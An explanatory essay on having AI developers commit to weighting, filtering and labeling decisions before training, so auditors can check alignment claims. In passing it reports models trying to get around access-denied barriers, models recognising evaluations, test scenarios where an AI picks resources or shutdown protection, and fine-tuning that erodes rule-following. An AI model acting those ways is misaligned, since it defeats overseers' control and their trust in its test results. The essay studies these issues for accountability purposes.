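# Committing to alignment data decisions before training as an accountability mechanism

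## What it would mean to fix data decisions before training

Large language models learn their behavior from data that their developers choose. A developer decides how much of each source to use, which documents to throw out, and what people or programs should reward when they rate the model's answers. These choices affect whether the model misleads its users or oversteps the access they give it. Developers also cite them publicly as reasons to believe that a model is "aligned", meaning roughly that it behaves as they intend. Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. One possible remedy is for the developer to record the relevant choices before training begins, in a form that nobody can secretly change later, so that outsiders can compare the plan with what was actually done in training.

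The idea closely resembles preregistration in science, in which researchers record a study's questions, methods and analysis in a dated registry before they know the results. Very little has been written about doing this for AI training data, and nobody seems to have worked out the proposal for alignment data. Much of the case for and against it therefore rests on reasoning from related proposals, such as registries for AI models or early disclosure to governments, and from medicine and psychology, which have longer experience with recording plans.

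A *data decision* is a choice about weighting, filtering or labeling. Weighting sets what share of training comes from each source. Filtering removes documents or passages by a rule or a classifier. A labeling rule is the written standard that people or models follow when they rate, rank or correct training examples.

### Where data enters training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the computing power. The model practices predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures. The largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual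 text, a good part of it synthetic (generated by other models). Because pretraining is so expensive, the team used small experiments to settle the key decisions in advance, and it chose the data mix by predicting full-scale benchmark scores. Developers therefore have a plan they could record before such a run. The team also updated the mix for a second phase of pretraining, and a commitment would have had to cover that too.

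Midtraining continues the same exercise on less data, chosen more carefully. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and applies it to any phase between pretraining and the later stages. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, reasoning, code and records of models carrying out tasks as agents. Midtraining involves the same kinds of data decisions as pretraining.

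In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each pairing an input with the sort of response the developer wants. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the effect as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. Somebody writes or selects those responses according to a labeling rule, and that rule is probably where the developer's idea of good conduct enters training most directly.

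In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces much of its own training material. The developer supplies tasks, the model attempts them, and a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts. Training then makes behavior that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward reflects people's preferences, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. In both cases, the developer's data decisions are which tasks to supply and what the grader rewards.

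The order of the last two stages varies. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, tested the result, and then ran supervised fine-tuning to address the gaps found in testing. Because the final examples depended on the test results, the team could have committed in advance to a rule for choosing them, but could hardly have committed to the examples themselves.

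### Claims, audits and commitments

An *alignment claim* is a developer's statement that a model behaves as intended, or that its training was meant to make it do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, makes a very loose one, calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, is more specific. It calls Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits improvements that run from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

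Part of that is a claim about behavior, and OpenAI backs it with tests. In one test, the model meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. The rest is a claim about how OpenAI made the model, and outsiders have little to check it against. In the card's section on data, OpenAI writes little more than that it used diverse datasets and filtered them through its processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information.

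Training data is of more interest because behavioral tests don't settle whether a model is aligned. Anthropic relied on its own automated assessment when it described misaligned behavior in its Claude Mythos 5 model as "low." But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that because the model was aware of being evaluated, its low rates of misbehavior were weak evidence about its alignment either way, the news site Transformer reported. Evidence about training would at least not depend on how the model behaves when tested.

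An *external audit* is a check of a developer's claim by someone the developer does not control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding practice, in which independent experts get deep and secure access to non-public information, including training processes. It separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim or commitment is true, from evaluation, which measures what a system or company is like. A data commitment mainly helps with verification. An auditor can measure how often a model misbehaves without knowing the developer's plans, but must see the plan to verify that the developer trained the model as planned. The auditor must also judge how far to trust the developer's evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the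 highest, but they regard the top two levels as not yet feasible.

A *commitment* is a dated record of a decision, made before the training run, that nobody can later alter unnoticed. The developer can publish the record itself or make a *sealed commitment* by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match the text if anyone edited it. The developer can then publish the text later or show it only to an auditor.

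Developers now publish most of their information about data with the finished model, including in model cards, system cards and the summaries of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires. Before enforcement began in August 2026, the think tank Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that providers were declining to publish these summaries. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, one day before the model's release. OpenAI ticked the form's largest box for quantity of text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", and described the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, and three of its own earlier models as generators of synthetic data. It gave no weights, filter thresholds or labeling rules. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*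 quotes a similarly general description from Anthropic for Claude 4: a "proprietary mix" of public web data and several other kinds.

More detail would not turn such documents into commitments. The K2 Team released 21.6 terabytes of training data, 380 checkpoints (saved copies of the models during training) and logs from 58 training runs. An auditor can therefore examine the training data very closely. But the team released this material with the finished models, and a dataset does not show which choices the team made before training and which it made after seeing how training was going.

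*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep a log during the training run, recording the sources of each part of the corpus, the filtering policies, the dataset versions that enter training, and any approvals or exceptions as a verifiable chain of events. If a developer dropped a filter in the sixth week, the log would show it. But a reader could tell whether the change was planned only if there was a plan to compare it with.

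### How near earlier proposals came

In 2023 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on AI accountability. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* proposed a confidential registry in which developers would "pre-register" large training runs with their home government before starting them. It suggested a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) per run. An entry could give the model's size and type, the total compute, the intended completion date, a safety plan and risk assessment, procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the responsible staff.

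Data is missing from that list, which is a little odd because the NTIA question that Anthropic was answering named "data selection" among the records developers might keep. Anthropic did not ask for safety plans to cover filtering or labeling, though they could. The purpose was also different. Anthropic wanted regulators to know early about runs that might bring new capabilities, and an early warning is useful even if the developer later changes the data. Anthropic added that "the pre-registration commitment could be public", but it probably meant the promise to register rather than the contents of the entry, since it had just asked for legal protection against disclosure of the registry.

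*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the amount, type and provenance of their training data. But they would register before deployment, when training is already over, and would mainly report information that already exists. A developer could revise its data as often as it liked during training and still file an accurate entry.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, including one to assess risks before and during training as appropriate. Belfield lists what a company could share before a training run, either publicly or with trusted parties such as its home government. The list includes dates, expected compute, expected capabilities, the teams that will test the model, and a description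 of the pretraining datasets. That description could cover how far the data includes biological sequences and what the company has done against data poisoning, the planting of corrupting material in a training set.

Belfield also sees value in people being able to ask, once a model is out, "did the company follow through with what they said they would do?" That question is about the testing teams and the support they would get. It would be a weak check on the dataset description, because a description of that kind rules out so little. For example, a statement that the corpus contains biological sequences is true whether they make up a thousandth of it or a tenth. The list also leaves out demonstrations, labeling rules and graders, where much of the alignment work happens.

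Some of Belfield's discussion of objections also applies to a real commitment. The paperwork should be a small burden, since a company planning an expensive run already has the information. Secrecy is a harder problem because companies often treat their datasets as commercially sensitive. Belfield also mentions the allegation that openness could expose scraped copyrighted material and provide evidence for lawsuits. Companies would presumably resist disclosing exact weights and thresholds more than they would a general description.

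As of December 2026, no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) appears to have publicly fixed its alignment data decisions before a training run, though some may do so internally. The closest public example is a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a constitution, a document that describes the character and principles it wants them to have. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of its former safety goals, the company undertook to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, which are used in the later stages of training, for conflicts with the constitution. It retired the goal on 19 October, explaining that the review had found nothing its existing processes were not already catching. The goal committed Anthropic to inspecting data, but not to using any particular weight,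 filter or rule.

The public may not see the constitution until after the model is released. Anthropic plans to publish the version it most recently trained on within 90 days of a relevant deployment, and it reserves the right to use further guidelines and human preference labels without publishing them. Until July 2026, the 90 days began when Anthropic updated the constitution internally, so the text could have become public before a long training run ended. Readers can trace this change because Anthropic keeps the old wording on the page with its dates. A data commitment would need a similar record, but Anthropic could edit this one because it is on Anthropic's own website.

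Two goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) could make a future commitment easier to check. The company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support evaluators embedded inside AI companies, and to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development activities by January 2027. Neither goal would fix a data decision before training, and Anthropic says the roadmap may change.

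### An invented example

The following case is invented, to give the argument definite numbers to work with. A developer plans to train a model on 500 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of what the largest K2-Horizon model saw in pretraining. Before the run it commits to three data decisions:

1. It will remove every document that scores above 0.8 on a named classifier, a smaller model that rates documents for unwanted content on a scale from 0 to 1.
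2. It will take 1% of the tokens, or 5 billion, from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI.
3. In reinforcement learning, it will let graders see the model's final answers but not the reasoning the model writes out beforehand.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents with examples of aligned AI systems to pretraining improved models' alignment scores. The rule about graders counts as a labeling decision because it determines what the scores may depend on. A developer might adopt it for fear that a model rewarded for its reasoning will learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader.

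After training, the developer will claim that the model picks the harmful action in under 10% of 4,000 fixed scenarios, or at most 399. An auditor would then have to check separately whether the run followed the three decisions and whether the count is right.

Suppose instead that the developer had made no commitment before training and had written a summary afterward, describing its text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", as OpenAI did for Astra. That description would be true whether the developer kept the cutoff at 0.8 throughout or loosened it to 0.95 halfway through to raise a disappointing benchmark score.

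## Weighting, filtering and labeling: what would be fixed, and how far it shapes behavior

The hypothetical developer promised to take 1% of its tokens from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. It could keep that promise by generating 5 billion tokens of such documents, or by generating 1 billion and showing each document to the model five times. Most data decisions involve more choices than a one-line promise covers, and a developer can change any of the others without breaking the promise.

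### Weighting

A developer's sources differ greatly in size, so it gives each one a weight that raises or lowers how often training draws on it. If source i contains nᵢ tokens and has weight wᵢ, its share of training is

pᵢ = wᵢnᵢ / (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + … + wₖnₖ)

where k is the number of sources. In a run of T tokens, the model sees each token of source i about pᵢT / nᵢ times on average.

Suppose the developer has 900 billion tokens of web text with a weight of 0.5, 15 billion tokens of reference works with a weight of 3, and 1 billion tokens of synthetic documents with a weight of 5. Multiplying sizes by weights gives 450, 45 and 5, which add up to 500, so the shares are 90%, 9% and 1%. In a run of 500 billion tokens, the model trains on about half of the web text once, the reference works three times and the synthetic documents five times. If the developer had 5 billion synthetic tokens and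 gave them a weight of 1, their share would still be 1%, but the model would train on each one only once.

Filtering also changes each source's share of training, even if the weights stay the same. If a filter removes a tenth of the web text, the first product falls from 450 to 405 and the total falls to 455, so the synthetic documents' share rises to 1.1%. A commitment therefore has to specify whether it fixes the weights or the shares, and what replaces the removed text.

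Researchers have replaced filtered documents in different ways. The filtered model in *Alignment Pretraining* was pretrained on 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique, because the team replaced the removed documents with random repeats of the ones it kept. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology relevant to weapons. In one version, they replaced the removed documents with others that had looked suspicious at first but passed a closer check, so the amount of science stayed about the same. They also published the makeup of their 50-billion-token midtraining mix to a hundredth of a percent, including 50.00% web pages, 22.90% academic papers and 7.37% Wikipedia. A developer could easily file a table like that before a training run.

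### Filtering

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has two stages. The first is a word search for scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. To build the list, the researchers had a language model pick out such terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics, which left 6,178 terms after pruning. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, went straight into the training data. The second stage was a classifier, which scored the remaining documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk scored above a threshold.

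The keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents in a test set (its *recall*), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted (its *precision*). The classifier is meant to restore the harmless ones, and how many it restores depends on its threshold. The pipeline removed 4.96% of the midtraining documents at a threshold of 0.0105, which the team mainly used, and 2.02% at 0.5 with the same keywords and classifier. In a mix of about 89 million documents, that is a difference of roughly 2.6 million.

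The following invented figures show the trade more fully. They assume a million documents, of which 10,000 are unwanted.

| Cutoff | Unwanted documents removed | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.8 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 300 |

Loosening the cutoff from 0.8 to 0.95 keeps 1,700 more harmless documents and lets in 3,000 more unwanted ones. A developer might have a legitimate reason to do this, for instance if the harmless documents are good science writing and the model is doing badly on science.

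A cutoff is also hard to interpret without its classifier. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and treated a grade of 3 or more as harmful. Retraining a classifier can change which documents score above a cutoff such as 0.8, so the commitment has to name an exact version.

Keyword rules are easier to check, since anyone with the list and the data can run the same search. *Alignment Pretraining* used keywords alone. Some terms, such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", were enough to remove a document on their own, so articles about electrical transformers were presumably removed too. Others counted only in combination, such as "robot" with "kills". The rule flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. It wrongly flagged a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for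 a free networking course, followed by a remark about "genocidal conflict" with another intelligent species. The researchers accepted such mistakes to miss as little as possible, and they advised against using the rule for production models.

The word "filter" can refer to different methods. *Deep Ignorance* removed flagged documents from the training data. Minder and colleagues kept them in the training files of their filtered model but switched off learning on their text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens within documents. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In another, the researchers replaced them with a placeholder. Unless the commitment explained the method, an auditor who searched the files for harmful documents would wrongly conclude that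 Minder and colleagues had not filtered at all.

Commercial developers seldom go into this much detail. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists categories of content removed by filtering, such as unnecessary personal data and "not safe for work" material, but its account of the filtering gives no threshold, classifier version or amount removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at several frontier developers that had mentioned filtering out harmful content, and found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

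### Labeling

Labeling is harder to specify in advance because it involves judgment. Human labelers follow *rater guidelines*, which tell them, for example, what to do when honesty and kindness conflict. Many developers now have models do much of the labeling from written instructions.

Labeling often produces *preference pairs*, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred one and less likely to produce responses like the other. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 260,000 pairs in post-training, and about a tenth of them concerned safety. These safety pairs mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, whereas the researchers were testing for deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. A commitment to include 26,000 "safety examples" would not have revealed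 this mismatch, which the researchers think explains why their best model got slightly worse during post-training.

In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores take the place of labels. For open-ended tasks, the grader is often a model with a *rubric*, a written list of what earns or loses points. The score can change if the developer edits the rubric, swaps the grading model, or lets the grader see more of the output. The invented developer fixed only what graders could see, by hiding the model's reasoning from them.

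The best-known published text of this kind is probably Anthropic's constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic published it in January 2026 but had already used a version in training. Soon after Claude Opus 4.5 was released in late 2025, a user got the model to recite a long document about its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on it (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*).

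The constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, but it doesn't determine any individual label. Suppose Claude is asked to free up disk space and finds old log files that belong to another team. One response leaves the files alone and reports them, and another moves them to a backup and reports that. A rater who cares most about staying within one's authority would prefer the first, while one who cares most about finishing the job safely might prefer the second, and both could find support in a text about good character. To predict the label, an outsider would need to know who or what applies the constitution, and with what further instructions.

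A developer could leave its constitution unchanged and still end up with a rather different model, because the training data also depends on other choices. Minder and colleagues wrote their own constitution and had a model add short first-person reflections, based on it, to about 10% of the pretraining documents. This also required separate guidelines on how to write reflections, human review of samples, and prompts tuned to the particular model that did the writing. In the later fine-tuning, keeping the same prompts but using ordinary answers instead of ones written from the constitution removed much of the benefit.

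Before labeling starts, a developer can commit to the guidelines, the prompts to be labeled and the version of any model that does the labeling, but not to the labels themselves. If people do the labeling, it could also commit to a procedure for settling disagreements between them.

### How much the data changed the models

*Alignment Pretraining* tests fairly directly whether such choices affect alignment. The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The first model got ordinary data. The second got data from which the keyword rule had removed most discussion of AI. The third and fourth got the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems taking misaligned actions for the third model and aligned actions for the fourth.

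The test has 4,174 questions, each with a short scenario and two options. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. The misaligned option always offers something useful to an AI with its own goals, such as resources or protection from shutdown. Guessing would score about 50%. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had written thousands of synthetic documents about similar scenarios. They held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect carried over to new situations.

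| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions | First set of questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The last column is for models told that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants. All four went through the same post-training.

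Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the held-back questions. In a side experiment, fiction with kind AI characters had much less effect than documents about high-stakes decisions, although both would fit the invented developer's description of "synthetic documents about well-behaved AI".

Adding misalignment documents made the model slightly worse at first, but after post-training it chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model did, at 21% against 34%. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to suppress. Timing seems to matter, because when they added misalignment documents only during midtraining, the rate after post-training was 42%, worse than for the unfiltered model. The midtraining-only model had seen about an eleventh as many tokens of misalignment documents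 as the one that scored 21%. So an auditor could know exactly what went into a model and still guess wrong about the direction of the effect. At a minimum, the commitment has to include the stage at which each source enters training.

The researchers trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary between identical runs. The test measures only which option a model picks in a brief written scenario, without tools or real tasks. As a check, the researchers gave the questions to the much stronger GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also means that a capable model can produce either score on request.

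Later training can also undo the benefit. When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on the alignment documents. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image generator whose original training data contained no unsafe images. Fine-tuning it on entirely safe images raised its rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%.

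Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can undo much of midtraining's effect on behavior. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They midtrained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favor profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

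The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues say their methods may not match what frontier companies do. Even so, the result suggests that a commitment covering only pretraining or midtraining data could miss the data that matters most. An auditor who checked the midtraining data of those two models would have found it identical. The fine-tuning sets are small enough to fingerprint in full, and the developer should probably do that wherever the examples exist in advance.

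It is less clear how early alignment data needs to enter training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents added only at the very end of base training worked nearly as well as documents added throughout. After post-training, and with no special instructions, models made misaligned choices 15% of the time when the documents were added at the end and 13% when they were added throughout. Minder and colleagues found that starting early was much better for following a constitution and for avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas. In the dilemmas, starting early beat adding reflections only at the end by about 4 percentage points in their smaller model and 19 in their larger one, which had 3 billion parameters. For resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), starting late was enough. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so their results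 may not conflict. But developers can't yet point to a settled recipe for producing an aligned model.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The evidence for filtering is stronger where the aim is to keep a model from knowing something. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with and without their filters, then tested them on biology questions as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. On multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones between 34% and 37%. In a harder version that did not show the options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give. Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge.

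The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, over ten times more than earlier safeguards added after pretraining could. But they could still use the dangerous information if it was in the prompt. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering worked better in larger protein models, but that fine-tuning could restore the lost abilities for about $80 even in the largest.

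Rathi and Radford got larger effects by filtering tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove medical ability while keeping related biology. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power. It would need about a thirtieth to match the largest document-filtered model. Token filtering does better because it can cut a medical passage out of an otherwise useful page.

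The threshold mattered here too. The researchers tried removing from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and stricter filters suppressed medical knowledge more but also did more damage to the model's other abilities. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and adding even a few more random errors to its output made the filter noticeably weaker.

None of this shows that filtering can give a model good values. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can't do so in the way it keeps out knowledge. A specific fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that never sees them has little chance of working it out. A tendency such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests needs no special knowledge, so it can emerge from almost any large body of text. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for alignment, but they did not test this.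 For now, if a developer keeps a filtering commitment, outsiders can infer more about what the model doesn't know than about how it will behave.

### What a precise commitment would have to state

The details that changed results in these experiments are a reasonable guide to what a commitment should contain. The table lists them alongside what the developer could still change if the commitment gave only a general description.

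| Decision | What a precise commitment states | What a vague one leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | A fingerprint and token count for each source, its weight or share at each training stage, the length of the run, and what replaces filtered text | How often documents repeat, when they enter training, and whether "synthetic documents" means stories or worked decisions |
| Filtering | The keyword list, classifier version and threshold, and whether the filter deletes, masks or replaces flagged text | How much the filter removes, how much it misses, and whether the cutoff moved during the run |
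| Demonstrations and preference pairs | The full guidelines, fingerprints of the prompts and any finished examples, the version and instructions of any labeling model, and a way to settle disagreements | Which of two defensible answers wins, and whether the examples cover the behavior in the developer's claim |
| Graders | The rubric text, the grader's version and instructions, what it can see, and how its scores become a reward | Whether the developer changed what earns a reward after seeing early results |

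## Why a plan fixed in advance makes a result more informative

Suppose a developer trains models with 20 different filter settings and publishes the alignment score of the best one. The score may be accurate, but learning about the other 19 models should make a reader less impressed by it. Scientists preregister studies partly to avoid this problem, by deciding in advance which result will count.

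### Prediction and explanation after the fact

*The Preregistration Revolution*, by Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, distinguishes prediction, collecting data to test an idea, from "postdiction", looking for an idea to explain data the researchers have already seen. Science needs both, but people easily mistake postdiction for prediction. For example, a biomedical researcher might predict that a treatment will improve health, measure five health outcomes, and then decide that the one that improved was the most relevant all along. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they would have predicted it, and they may misremember what they set out to test.

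After a training run, a developer has dozens of evaluation scores, some of them better than the previous model's, and can probably think of something in the training data that would explain the improvements. The explanation may be right. But the developer could also have found an explanation if different scores had improved, so outsiders learn little from the fact that this one fits.

### How much luck can add

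Researchers often design a statistical test so that it gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A single test then has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For 20 independent tests, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Readers can correct for this only if they know about all 20 tests. They could, for instance, require each test to meet a 0.25% significance level instead of 5%, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%.

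Training scores have the same problem. Suppose 20 filter settings are equally good, but random choices in training make scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the 20 will average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring setting will look about 5.6 points better than average by luck alone. The table shows how this changes with the number of settings and the amount of variation.

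| Equally good settings tried | Standard deviation 0.5 points | 3 points | 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 8.2 |

The last column uses a figure from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, in which Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training datasets by the accuracy of the resulting models. They later trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the data. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, so they gave up five conclusions they had already written down. They had also preregistered a prediction that carefully selected examples would beat randomly chosen ones by more than 2 points, but the difference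 was half a point.

Three runs are too few to measure the variation well. Some results also vary much less than others. For example, all three of those models reliably reasoned in Greek. Averages over many tasks tend to vary less too. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), the average score on a suite of tests had a standard deviation of at most 0.56 points when the training data was drawn with different random seeds. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for an average over ten tasks, although those runs differed only in the last tenth of training. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they trained on the same data in the same order.

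For the largest models, even the developer may not know how much scores vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats retraining large models with different seeds as too expensive and estimates the noise from the last few checkpoints of a single run instead. An outsider who sees a 4-point improvement in an alignment score usually can't tell whether it is larger than chance alone would produce.

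### Fixing the data is not fixing the test

A developer that commits to its data decisions fixes the inputs to training, but not which evaluations count, what score is good enough, or which version of the model has to achieve it. The hypothetical developer from earlier promised to filter at a cutoff of 0.8, to take 1% of its tokens from synthetic documents, and to hide the model's reasoning from graders. It later claims that the model picks the harmful action in under 10% of 4,000 scenarios. What outsiders can infer from that claim depends on what the developer fixed beforehand.

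| Fixed before training | What the developer can still do | What outsiders can infer from a result under 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adjust both the data and the test until the result looks good | Some combination of data and test gave a good score |
| The three data decisions | Choose the scenarios, the instructions, the 10% limit or the best of several runs after seeing scores | The developer trained the model as planned and has a test that it passes |
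| The test | Adjust the data until the model passes, for instance by adding documents that resemble the scenarios | The model passes a test that the developer didn't choose to flatter it, but may have trained it for |
| Both | Very little, provided it also discloses every run | The planned training produced a model that passed the planned test |

The second kind of commitment is weak. Suppose the developer's recipe produces models that pick the harmful action 13% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. One run has about a 16% chance of scoring below 10%. If the developer trains five models and reports the best, the chance rises to 58%, and with twenty it is 97%. Every one of those models could follow the three data decisions exactly, so an auditor who checked the reported model's training data would find nothing wrong.

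Few developers could afford to pretrain a frontier model 20 times, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are much cheaper to repeat, and evaluations are cheaper still. Choosing among tests is therefore probably a greater danger than choosing among training runs. For instance, GPT-5.2's score on the questions from *Alignment Pretraining* depended almost entirely on the instructions it was given.

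Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. She tested whether language models display anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull one's estimates toward it. She ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the system prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, among other things. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a check on the finding.

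Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are cheap, because researchers can try many versions without leaving a trace. She is responding to some economists who see little benefit in preregistering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. They think preregistration suits traditional experiments, whose high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro's argument seems even stronger for commercial models, because outsiders often can't rerun the developer's tests.

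If one of the 20 models picks the harmful action in 7% of the scenarios because of a lucky run, 7% is still its true rate on those scenarios, and customers would have some reason to prefer it. But the result doesn't show that the data decisions caused the low rate or would produce it again in the next model. The model will also probably do somewhat worse on new scenarios, because the developer chose it for its score on the old ones.

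If outsiders only want to know how the model behaves, committing to the test is probably worth more than committing to the data. But a developer that knows the test can train for it. Without holding back some of its test questions, *Alignment Pretraining* could not have shown that the benefit of its documents carried over to new situations. A data commitment makes it harder to train for the test unnoticed, and it is still useful if the model recognizes that it is being tested.

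### What makes a commitment binding

The plan's date has to come before the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) ensured this by registering a protocol on 25 March 2026 for testing models that companies had not yet released. The protocol also specified which future models would qualify: mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, excluding small and special-purpose variants. The first to qualify, Grok 4.20, provided the main test, and the tests on the next five were exploratory.

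Even if cryptography can prove when a developer committed to its data decisions, the developer has usually tried them on small models first, so it already has some idea of what will work. Vaccaro's template deals with a similar problem by having researchers disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. She says that trying 15 prompts before registering one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about it. The same applies to a developer that tried 15 cutoffs on small models before settling on 0.8.

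A plan fixed in advance makes a result more informative only if the plan is detailed enough that the developer could break it and the prediction is definite enough that it could fail. Almost any action or result would fit "We will filter harmful content" and "the model will be safer." *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, calls for developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered those criteria beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

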